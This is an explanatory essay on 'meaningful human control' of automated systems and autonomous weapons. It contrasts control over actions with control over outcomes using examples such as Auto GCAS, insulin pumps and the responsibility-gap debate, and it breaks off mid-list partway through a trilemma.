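# Meaningful human control of automated systems and weapons: control over actions and control over outcomes

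## What it means to control an action or an outcome

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for how much and what kind of control people must keep over automated systems. A British campaign group put it forward for weapons in 2013. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to cars, medicine and artificial intelligence in general, but they still disagree about what it requires. Much of the disagreement arises because "control" can mean control over the steps of a task or control over its outcome.

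In an office corridor, the first person to arrive switches the lights on, and the last to leave should switch them off. Then the department installs a sensor that turns the lights on when somebody walks in and off when the corridor is empty. One could say that the department now controls the lights, because it wanted them on when people are there and off when they have gone home, and it gets this without relying on tired people to remember a switch. One could equally say that the sensor controls them, or that nobody does, since no person decides any longer whether the lights go off on a given evening. The example comes from *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, by the philosophers Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014), which favours the view that the department is in control.

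*Control over actions* is a person's ability to decide or direct the individual steps of a task. *Control over outcomes* is a person's ability to get the result they intend, whoever or whatever carries out the steps. The sensor took away the staff's control over one action, flipping the switch, but quite possibly increased their control over the outcome.

Both definitions describe control as an ability. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish this capacity from the activity of controlling, which consists of watching, checking and steering. Either can exist without the other. They imagine a security guard who watches the entrance to a bank all night, but has no control over the robbers who, she learns in the morning, got in from underneath. An adult walking down a pavement has full control over their steps while paying no attention to them. So seeing a person work hard at a task is fairly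 weak evidence that they control how it turns out.

Control is an ability, so it also requires more than luck. Suppose the university's administrators install the lights without asking the department, and the lights happen to suit all the staff. On Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's view, the staff still do not control the result, because they have no part in any decision that could change it. If they had voted for the lights in a meeting and could vote them out again, they would have control even without an off switch on the wall. The two philosophers require more in war. A political leader who approves the use of autonomous drones, with no means of shutting them down, may be responsible for what follows but no longer controls the drones. The philosophers concede that exact criteria are hard to establish, and the two cases leave open how much say a person needs and how quickly it must take effect.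 But the cases show that counting how often things go as somebody wished is not enough to measure control over outcomes.

### Direct control and delegation

A person has *direct control* when they perform or steer each step of a task as it unfolds. *Delegation* means handing a task to another person or a machine while keeping the aim and some say over how the other pursues it. This definition is preferable to one that includes a loss of control, because it leaves open whether people who delegate have less control afterwards. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025), for example, describes delegation as a transfer of decision-making autonomy and control from the person to the robot, which would make the loss true by definition. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio hold that a person who delegates gives away the activity of controlling but may well keep the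 control.

People rarely delegate everything at once. A driver can use cruise control and still steer. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, whose work *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) summarises, set out a scale from full human control to full automation. They argued that the right level depends on the function, so a single system may sit at several levels. *Assistant or Actor?* studied people who used OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out general computer tasks. Some reported that it had written files or sent emails without warning. They had handed over a task without realising that it would involve these steps.

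How much control people feel they have is separate from how much they have. The bank guard, for instance, presumably felt in control. The same study cites research by Adam and colleagues, which suggests that users perceive more control when they start the delegation themselves than when the system starts it.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

*Automation* means that a machine performs all or part of a task that a person would otherwise perform. *Autonomy* is harder to define. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends the use of some autonomous weapons, explains it with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit turns the heating or air conditioning on and off to hold that temperature. It is automatic because anyone can state the rule and predict the result. Another version uses sensors to estimate how warm the occupant feels, and learns from experience how clothing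 and sunlight affect the estimate. It lowers the temperature when the occupant wears a thick sweater, for example. Wood counts this version as autonomous because it adjusts itself to a complicated mix of conditions and its user cannot always tell right away why it did so.

No sharp line separates the two thermostats. Autonomy in this sense also does not imply a will or a capacity for choice. Wood maintains that such machines execute processes and do not, strictly speaking, make decisions. Article 36, the group behind the phrase "meaningful human control", has a similar view of weapons. In a background paper for diplomats, it argued that a machine runs a process whose results a human commander has to anticipate, and does not apply the law (Article 36, 2016).

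Military writers describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects a response and carries it out. A person *in the loop* takes part in each decision. A person *on the loop* watches and can override. A person *off the loop* can do neither after release. A thermostat that needed its owner's approval before every change would keep the owner in the loop, while one that runs by itself with a dial within reach puts the owner on the loop. Wood also imagines a thermostat that accepts new settings only early in the morning, so its owner is off the loop for the rest of the day.

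The terms for autonomy in weapons depend on who chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person picks the target, even though nobody steers the missile after launch. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition depends on what the weapon is able to do, so a weapon may meet it even while an operator is ready to switch it off. The Pentagon's current wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

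The Congressional Research Service doesn't follow that usage and treats supervised weapons as a contrasting category. As recently as July 2026, Tan complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

By the Pentagon's definition, such weapons have existed for decades. One is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems that protect ships, vehicles or bases. An attacking missile may leave too little time for a person to respond, so the crew sets the rules for firing in advance, decides when to switch the system on, and watches so that it can switch the system off if circumstances change. Nobody presses a button for each target. The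 Department of Defense's 2012 directive permitted such weapons for local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and barred their use to select people as targets.

In a House of Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons, but that a few defensive systems could run in "automatic mode" with a person setting the parameters.

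The crew of a ship with a Phalanx has given up control over the actions of choosing each target and firing at it. The crew wants the ship to survive and the gun to hit nothing friendly. Whether it controls that outcome depends on how well the system performs and how well the crew understands it. Control over the outcome failed with a similar system in 2003, when the US Patriot air defence system shot down two coalition aircraft during the invasion of Iraq and killed the pilots.

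A person in the loop may still have little control over the outcome. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. This person takes part in every shot but knows nothing about the targets and has no influence over what the shots achieve. Heather Roff, who helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control from 2014 onwards, would drop the concept of the loop. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she called it an unhelpful construct and pointed out that nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after its release, whether a sling or a nuclear missile. That may be too harsh, since the loop terms do describe who can intervene and when, but they don't establish whether the result will be the one that person intended.

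### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that this promise was too weak, because a human will always set some parameters for a machine's mission. It called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with requirements for information, human action and accountability. The phrase later spread from weapons to automated driving, medicine and AI in general.

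The adjective "meaningful" was a placeholder from the start. Article 36 wrote in its 2016 paper that "appropriate" or "effective" would have left the same question open. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that the phrase was a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why it appealed to governments, among them that it is easy to understand and that it let diplomats talk about weapons without first defining autonomy.

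The phrase "meaningful human control" is also vague enough to cover both kinds of control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) explains it as control over the selection and engagement of targets, which sounds like control over actions, but then quotes an explanation from Article 36 that adds the effects of the weapons' use. Article 36's 2016 paper requires human judgment in each attack, but it also calls control a mechanism for achieving the commander's intent, and says that predictability matters because it links that intent to the likely outcome. A standard can require both kinds of control without ranking them as long as the person who directs the steps is also the one who best secures the result.

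### Has control gone up or down?

Machines can separate control over an action from control over its outcome. Suppose the corridor lights stayed on all night one evening in ten when people had to remember the switch, but only one evening in a hundred with the sensor. The staff chose the sensor and can have it removed. If a machine produces the intended result more often than a person could, has human control increased or decreased?

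*The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) named the puzzle that people often bring in new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the technology is taking control away from them. The same kind of case can be described in opposite ways. Abbink and colleagues mention that a self-driving car does not get drunk, and present this as a reason to relax human control for the sake of safety. Someone focused on the outcome could say that the passenger, who wants to get home alive, has gained control.

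On one view, human control has increased, because controlling something means being able to bring about the result one intends, and the machine has made people better able to do that. On the opposing view, it has decreased, because people control only what they themselves decide or direct, and they now decide and direct less, however good the results. Saying that one kind of control rose and the other fell does not quite settle the matter, because a law or moral rule that requires "human control" has to say which kind it requires and whether more of one can make up for less of the other.

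## How handing over a task can increase control over its result

The claim that people can gain control by handing a task to a machine rests on a comparison with skilled action. A good tennis player sends the ball where they want without looking at the racket or thinking about the swing, while a beginner does both and misses. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that the good player has handed the details of the stroke to unconscious bodily processes. Nobody would say that this player has lost control of the shot, and the two philosophers see no reason in principle to say so when the processes run in a machine.

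### The argument from delegation

The argument starts from the point that control is an ability and doesn't require attention, as when people type a familiar PIN. Direct, conscious control is therefore only one way of controlling something, and a fairly unusual one.

People do bring their attention back when conditions are bad. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle on a mountaineer who thinks about each step while crossing icy rocks in a high wind in the dark. They treat the mountaineer as an exception, which shows that people normally walk without thinking about each step.

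When people no longer have to attend to one part of a task, they can attend to another. A player who no longer has to watch the racket, for example, can watch the opponent. The two philosophers think that people who could free their attention in this way but don't are making a mistake.

Delegation also gives the task to a better performer, and the argument depends mostly on this step. A player usually stops attending to the swing because it has become good. Similarly, a department would normally let a sensor control its corridor lights because the sensor is better than tired staff at switching them off. In GAEI's *Are drones out of control?*, a guest post for an ethics website, Di Nucci gives the example of a bicycle locked in a courtyard. He could guard it all day, but the lock does the job better and leaves him free to work. He compares this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of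 "choosing not to choose", where a person leaves a decision to somebody who knows more about the options. The person who defers has still made a choice, and Di Nucci thinks that a person who delegates control is likewise still exercising it.

The weaker version of the conclusion is that delegation need not reduce control, and the stronger version is that it may increase it. The 2014 paper does not choose between them, because either is enough to answer someone who fears machines only because they take over the steps of a task. In his guest post, Di Nucci goes further and argues that delegation *normally* increases control, whether the delegate is a person or a system.

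Di Nucci's book *The Control Paradox* applies the idea to politics. Voters hand power to representatives to be governed better, and then many feel they have lost their say. Di Nucci suggests that this lack of direct control may contribute to populism. He considers the paradox about machines only apparent, because people hand over the work of controlling but not control itself.

An obvious objection to comparing a drone with an arm is that people know their own bodies from the inside, and an arm does not short-circuit and fly away as a drone can. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio reply that bodies malfunction too, and that people are often ignorant of what moves them. They cite experiments in which words associated with old age made people walk more slowly without noticing. They acknowledge that other researchers have disputed these experiments, and their argument depends little on them. The reply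 counts against a difference in principle between arms and drones, but a large practical difference remains. A tennis player has had years of feedback from one arm and can start paying attention to it again in the middle of a rally, while the buyer of a machine often has only a manual and the results of whatever tests the manufacturer chose to run.

The step about the better performer can also fail. The two philosophers admit in a footnote that a department might automate its lights because of commercial pressure, even if the sensor is no better than the staff. They also limit their conclusion to cases where the person keeps overall control of the system. So the argument shows only that automation can increase control when the machine is better at the task and the person keeps overall control of it. Whether a particular machine meets these conditions is a question of fact.

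### Reliability without control

A machine can deserve complete trust in its performance without being under its user's control, because it may do the same thing whatever the user wants. Good performance and control are easy to confuse, and Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, come close to equating them. They call control direct when a system depends on a person, for example because an operator can override it, and they define indirect control as the level of trust one can have in the system's performance.

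In an invented example, a gardener wants a greenhouse roof vent closed on cold nights and open on warm ones. When the gardener works the vent by hand, it closes on 70 of every 100 nights when the gardener means to close it. On the other 30, the latch slips or the gardener forgets. The wind also blows it shut on 30 of every 100 nights when the gardener does not mean to close it. The gardener then buys a motor with a switch. Now the vent closes on 95 of every 100 nights when the gardener wants it closed, and on only 5 of every 100 when the gardener does not. A neighbour's greenhouse has a sealed timer, which a previous owner set and nobody can reach. It closes the vent on 95 of every 100 nights, regardless of whether the neighbour wants it closed.

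A rough measure of a person's control over an outcome is the chance that it happens when they give the instruction, minus the chance that it happens when they don't.

| Invented case | Vent closes with the instruction | Vent closes without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 70 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 40 points |
| Motor with a switch | 95 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 90 points |
| Sealed timer | 95 in 100 | 95 in 100 | 0 points |

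The motor more than doubles the gardener's control, even though the gardener no longer touches the vent. The timer closes the vent just as reliably as the motor, but it gives the neighbour no control. In a cold month the neighbour might never notice, because the vent does what the neighbour would have asked for. The neighbour is in the same position as the staff whose administrators installed reliable corridor lights without consulting them.

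The difference between the two figures doesn't show how often the vent closes when the gardener wants it open. Suppose a cheaper motor closed the vent on 95 nights in 100 with the instruction and on 40 without it. The difference would be 55 points, compared with 40 by hand, but the vent would close against the gardener's wishes more often than before. If one hot night with the vent closed would kill the seedlings, the gardener would be right to keep using the latch. The figures are also averages over whichever nights were measured, and they don't show how long an instruction takes to have an effect. It is therefore worth asking for both figures and how they were obtained.

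### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Military pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Some of these pilots are concentrating on a target, and others are in cloud and have lost track of which way is up because the inner ear stops registering a slow, steady turn. Hard manoeuvres can also drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. An aircraft flying at 600 miles an hour covers four and a half miles in that time, during which the pilot has no direct control that an automated system could take away.

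The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that entered service on F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, describes how it works on its web page *Auto GCAS*. The software continuously combines the aircraft's position and capabilities with a stored map of the terrain. When it predicts an imminent collision, it waits until the last moment when recovery is still possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override it.

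The takeover is short. Lockheed Martin describes an F-16 student pilot who blacked out in a hard turn, woke up while the aircraft was already recovering, and pulled harder to help the recovery. A related system for the older F/A-18 Hornet levels the wings, pulls the aircraft up and returns the controls to the pilot at a safe altitude, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

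The timing matters for the second figure in the greenhouse table. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that pulled up every time would keep them alive but ruin the mission. Air Combat Command, which runs most of the Air Force's fighters, has a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. One of the two squadrons testing the Hornet version made 16 flights over desert and mountains just to check that the system did not activate falsely. The system was meant to recover the aircraft when the pilot needed it to and not interfere at other times, which is much harder to build than an aircraft that stays away from the ground.

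#### How many pilots has it saved?

The Air Force's 2022 figure, which The Aviationist repeated in November 2025, is 12 F-16s and three F-22 stealth fighters. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots aboard 12 F-16s. The F-22 carries one person, so if both counts refer to the same F-16s, the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

The count depends on judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and the people making them disagree about the F-22s. Popular Science obtained summaries of all three events for its article *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In June 2020 a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled the aircraft past vertical, to 135 degrees, and it began to dive. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 miles an hour, and the recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground. In March 2021 a pilot searching for an opponent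 in a practice dogfight flew towards the Pacific at about 800 miles an hour. The software righted the aircraft 1,730 feet above the water.

In the earliest of the three events, over the Gulf of Mexico in December 2016, the software sounded an alarm but did not take control. The pilot had not noticed that the nose was low, and the aircraft was descending at 9,400 feet a minute. The alarm sounded at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds from the sea at that rate, and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center counts this as a save because the pilot would probably have kept descending without the alarm. Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaska event, on the advice of a different safety office in the Pentagon.

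The Safety Center seems right that the alarm mattered, but the 2016 event supports a different claim from the other two because the machine supplied information and the pilot kept control over the action. A warning is enough for a pilot who is awake and able to act on it, but the warning system already fitted to the US Navy's newer F/A-18 Super Hornets cannot help one who has passed out. According to Aviation Week, the Navy concedes that an automatic system could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades and is now going to install one.

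The strongest cases are those in which the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two such cases over the Nevada test range, where the software engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke up during the recovery. It is hard to think of another way either could have survived.

A list of saves is still weak evidence of how large the effect is. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. If such collisions cause 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, the system could prevent about 74% of the total. Comparing collisions per flying hour before and after 2014 would give better evidence of what the system has achieved than this estimate of what it can do.

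Colonel Matthew Crowell, the Air Force's chief of aviation safety, who had flown with the system since 2014, told The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) that it "takes over control of the airplane". It does take over the actions, but the pilot seems to gain control over the outcome as well as safety. The pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground, can override the software while awake, and flies freely when there is no danger, so the case looks much more like the motor than the sealed timer. The F-22 is the clearest example because the pilot sets the minimum altitude that its version uses. A pilot who later blacks out therefore gets a result they asked for in advance.

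### Automated insulin delivery

Medicine offers better evidence, because researchers can randomly assign people to use a machine. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they must take it and match the dose to meals, exercise, illness and sleep. Too little insulin damages blood vessels and nerves over the years, and too much can make a person lose consciousness the same night. In an automated insulin delivery system, a program reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. With most systems, the user still enters meals by hand.

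*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) reports a trial of 168 people aged 14 to 71. Of these, 112 received a system that dosed insulin automatically, and the other 56 received a pump and a sensor without automatic dosing. The outcome was the share of time that a person's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre, the usual target range. This share rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Both groups had pumps and could see their glucose readings, so the gain came from handing over the dosing.

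*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva and colleagues, 2025) studied 319 adults with the disease, all of whom took insulin. Two thirds received an automated system, and the rest kept their existing insulin method and received a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, time in the target glucose range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it, a difference of 14 points. Some of the gain may have come from using a pump at all, which makes this comparison a little less clean.

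People in the automated groups made fewer dosing decisions and came closer to the result they wanted, as the argument from delegation predicts. The trials are much stronger evidence of this than a count of near misses, but they measure only one of the two figures in the greenhouse table. Everyone aimed for the same range, and neither trial was designed to test whether a person who wanted a different result could get it. There is some reason to think they could, within limits, since many systems let the user ask for a higher glucose level before exercise, and anyone can take the pump off.

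### When the gain fails

Paul Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that to have "effective control" over an unsupervised machine, a person must be able to predict what it will do where they use it, including when it will fail, and must be able to correct it when it does. Scharre was writing about the safety of weapons and left aside what would make control morally meaningful, but both requirements apply equally to a pump or a vent.

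#### The wrong aim

A machine carries out the instruction it has, which may differ from what the person wanted. For example, Popular Science reports that the F-16 and F-35 versions adjust the recovery height to the terrain below, whereas the F-22 version uses a fixed altitude floor. On that description, a floor that a pilot chose for flight over the sea would not protect the aircraft from a mountain taller than the floor, even though the software would have followed the pilot's instruction.

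Human delegates also go wrong this way, sometimes deliberately. The essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (spinellis.gr) warns of delegates who pursue the measured target instead of the desired outcome, or who hide problems. Its main example is Nick Leeson, a trader who in effect ran both the trading and the office meant to record it. His concealed losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995. The inquiry blamed managers who had not understood what they had delegated.

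Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio name two situations in which direct, conscious control is preferable. The first is a conflict of this kind, where the routine that guides the behaviour may clash with the person's wider goals. The second is a risk that somebody else takes over the routine and turns it against the person. In 2015 two hackers showed that they could do this to certain cars on the road by remotely operating the steering, brakes and transmission. A hijacked machine may still respond perfectly to instructions, but the hijacker then has the control measured by the difference of 90 points.

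#### Conditions that nobody tested

On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22s crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. Scharre reports that the Air Force nearly lost the jets. The aircraft's designers knew about the date line, but no test had revealed what the software would do there. Scharre calls this kind of weakness brittleness. A machine may outperform people under normal conditions and then fail badly outside them, where a person would have improvised.

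More testing helps only up to a point. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous checking has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 has more than 20 million lines. Even at those lower rates, it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. Engineers can't test every combination of conditions to find the harmful ones.

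More capable software can cope with a wider range of situations, but the limits of that range are harder to find. Scharre notes that a complex system may behave predictably nearly all the time, but its user will have difficulty knowing when it will stop doing so. If nobody measured the motor's performance in a storm, the figures of 95 and 5 can't be used to predict how it will behave in one.

#### No way to change the instruction

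The sealed timer is the extreme case, but an instruction can also come too late. Scharre defines a system's "damage potential" as the harm it could do from the start of a failure until a person can correct it. This depends on the task, the place and the person's access to the controls. He compares a self-driving car moving slowly with an attentive driver to one travelling at highway speed in dense traffic. Both have a steering wheel and a brake. These add real protection in the slow car, but in the fast one, especially if the driver is inattentive, he calls them "merely the illusion of control".

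Auto GCAS is a favourable case partly because the pilot delegates only one manoeuvre, for a few seconds, when almost any other course would end in a crash. A person who delegates a whole task for hours gives the machine far more time to go wrong before anybody can give it a new instruction.

#### Lost skill

People who stop performing a task get worse at it. In November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group concerned with private and other non-airline flying, warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). The warning does not include an estimate of how many crashes this explains. Auto GCAS prevents crashes of the same type, but it takes over only for seconds and otherwise leaves the pilot to fly, whereas an autopilot that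 flies for hours leaves the pilot out of practice. People who watch a machine also tend to stop paying attention, which is a separate problem.

Losing a skill barely changes the average result if the skill is rarely needed. Suppose the greenhouse motor works on 98 nights in 100, and the gardener closes the vent by hand on the other two. With the old skill, worth 40 points, the average difference is 89 points. If lack of practice halves that skill to 20 points, the average is 88.6. The gardener would hardly notice the change in a year's records, but would have only half as much control as before on nights when the motor is broken. Ryle's mountaineer, by contrast, could return to careful, conscious walking because he still had the skill.

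#### Faults that every copy shares

Scharre points out that different people in the same situation may reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. Identical machines can all make the same mistake, because a flaw in one is likely to be present in the others.

If 100 human operators each err independently 2% of the time, they make an average of two errors in every round of 100 decisions. If 100 copies of a machine replace them, and the machine's only fault is a shared one that has a 1% chance of appearing in any given round and makes every copy fail, the average falls to one error per round.

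But the errors are distributed differently across rounds. The human operators complete a round without error only about 13% of the time. Ten or more of them err in the same round about once in 29,000 rounds, and the chance that all 100 do is negligible. The machines make no errors in 99 rounds out of 100, and all of them fail in the other round.

Which is better depends on how much damage the errors do. If vents stick in 100 unconnected greenhouses, the damage is 100 times that of one, and the machines are the better choice because they average fewer errors. Scharre is concerned with cases where the damage grows faster than the number of failures. A single weapon firing on friendly troops is a tragedy, but armies have survived many such incidents. A whole fleet doing so at once could lose a battle, or start a war during a crisis. He therefore argues that armed forces should consider the total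 damage that all weapons of one type in use at the same time could do, even when each is less likely to fail than a weapon under human control.

The example overstates how independent people are. Soldiers share training, orders and bad intelligence, and a false report can mislead a hundred of them at once. The example also leaves out an advantage of shared software, which is that engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy, whereas a hundred people have to learn the lesson one by one. These points reduce the difference between soldiers and software but don't remove it, because engineers can correct a fault only after someone has discovered it. If every copy is in use under the same conditions, that may not happen until they all fail together. An operator can recover some of the protection that human variety gave by installing new software on a few machines first, and on the rest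 only after those have worked for a while.

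## Controlling a risk without controlling each event

The gardener with the motorised vent asked for one specific result. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack enemy vehicles has not chosen a particular target, and may learn only afterwards what the weapon hit. Many people think that nobody can be responsible for something they don't control, so philosophers have mostly approached the commander's control by asking who is responsible when such a weapon kills people it shouldn't have.

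### The responsibility gap argument

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody is responsible, though a person who had done the same would be. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained why ordinary machines rarely create one. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, somebody who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

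Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that led it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered since landing. The accident doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be responsible for them.

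Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime, and considered its designers and programmers, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine itself. He rejected all of them. With the steps of both authors put together, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it.
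2. The commander does not control whom an autonomous weapon attacks.
3. So the commander is not responsible when the weapon wrongly kills somebody.
4. The designers and programmers do not control whom it attacks either, so they are not responsible.
5. The weapon is not responsible, because it is not a moral agent.
6. So nobody is responsible for the death, although a soldier who had killed the same person would be.
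7. In a just war, there must be somebody whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths.
8. So it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

Matthias ended his argument at the gap because he thought society could not realistically give up learning machines. Sparrow added the last two steps and concluded that using the weapons would be unethical.

The principle that responsibility requires control is old and widely accepted. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates it with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, she is not to blame for the damage. The case against the commander's responsibility therefore depends on the claim that the commander lacks control. In a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017), Sparrow says that anyone who blames the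 officer must accept that officers are sometimes responsible for "actions over which they had no control".

### Robust tracking control

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes that claim. In his main case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone mistakes a column of surrendering soldiers for one and bombs them. Himmelreich accepts that the drone "decides", but only in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop at a light about to turn red. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that a responsibility gap would be a serious problem.

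He then gives a definition of control, which he calls *robust tracking control*. A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order the person can give;
2. if they gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
3. if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

An "order" is any instruction that the person or machine receiving it can follow. In the case he calls Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it would also have done so in similar situations. Without the order, it would not have attacked the compound. The commander therefore controls whether the weapon bombs the compound, even though the weapon carries out the attack.

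The words "in all relevantly similar situations" rule out luck. On the usual philosophical reading, "if she gave the order, the compound would be destroyed" is true whenever she gave the order and the compound was destroyed, even by a fluke. Himmelreich wants the result to follow the order reliably. He leaves open which situations count as relevantly similar, though this matters a good deal.

#### Why raising the probability is not enough

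Himmelreich points out that controlling an outcome takes more than making it more likely, because the outcome must also not occur when the person gives no order. Suppose a flood has a 40% chance of destroying a bridge, and a commander can order engineers to blow it up. If the explosives are certain to work, the order raises the chance of collapse from 40% to 100%. But the commander doesn't control whether the bridge collapses, because the flood may destroy it even without the order.

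The same condition fails if a second commander would have bombed the compound anyway. Himmelreich avoids this complication by assuming that commanders' areas of authority do not overlap, which he calls an idealised model of a military organisation.

By the greenhouse measure, the commander of the bridge would have 60 points of control. Himmelreich's test is stricter, since it requires the chance of the outcome to be 100% with the order and 0% without it across the relevant situations. Even the gardener's motor, at 95% and 5%, would fail the test if those situations included the nights when it jams. To allow for such failures, Himmelreich keeps the test as it is but lets the outcome be described more loosely, such as "either this happens or that happens". His answer to the responsibility gap depends on this looser description.

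Unlike control over outcomes, robust tracking control does not depend on what the person intended or ordered. If a faulty weapon destroyed its own base whenever its commander sent it out, and only then, the commander would have robust tracking control over the destruction of the base. This makes some sense when assigning responsibility, because the commander could have prevented the destruction. But the commander would have very little of the control people want when they delegate a task.

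### A particular target and a range of possible targets

Command 2 is closer to how armed forces would use an autonomous weapon. A commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, then loses contact with it, as planned. The weapon identifies a target that it can attack only if it acts immediately. It attacks, and the target turns out to be legitimate.

In similar situations, the same order might have led the weapon to bomb another target or none. The commander therefore does not have robust tracking control over this bombing, and Himmelreich accepts that. He argues that the commander does control something broader, and distinguishes:

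- the *particular outcome*, in which the weapon bombs this target; and
- the *probabilistic outcome*, in which the weapon bombs some target or none.

The particular outcome is one of the possibilities that make up the probabilistic outcome. The weapon may bomb something if the commander gives the order, and will bomb nothing otherwise. Himmelreich concludes that a person can control a risk of harm without controlling the harm itself, much as people do when they make a decision without knowing how it will turn out.

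Himmelreich supports this with a thought experiment called Random Killing. A killer has two people at his mercy and a machine that will kill exactly one of them at random. He turns it on, and the first victim dies. The killer had no control over which of the two would die, yet he is plainly responsible. Himmelreich thinks this is partly because the killer controlled whether either of them would die.

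The killer also had bad intentions, whereas the drone's commander wanted the drone to spare people who surrendered. Himmelreich therefore adds a case called Failed Rescue. An injured climber will die without help, and everyone knows that a rescue would be risky. The head of the mountain rescue service orders rangers to try. The climber and one of the rangers die. The head of the service wanted both to live, but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking. Whether the head also deserves blame depends on the evidence they had and how carefully they weighed it.

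By "responsible", Himmelreich means that other people may justifiably react to someone for what that person brought about. They may blame the person or just demand an explanation, and an apology may be due even for an accident. He claims that the drone's commander is at least answerable in this way for having taken the risk.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The reply has an awkward consequence. If responsibility requires control, and the commander controls only the risk, then the commander seems to be responsible for the risk and not for the bombing. Most people would say that the commander is responsible for the bombing. Himmelreich presents the conflict as a trilemma, a set of three claims of which at least one must be false:

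- The commander does not control the particular bombing.
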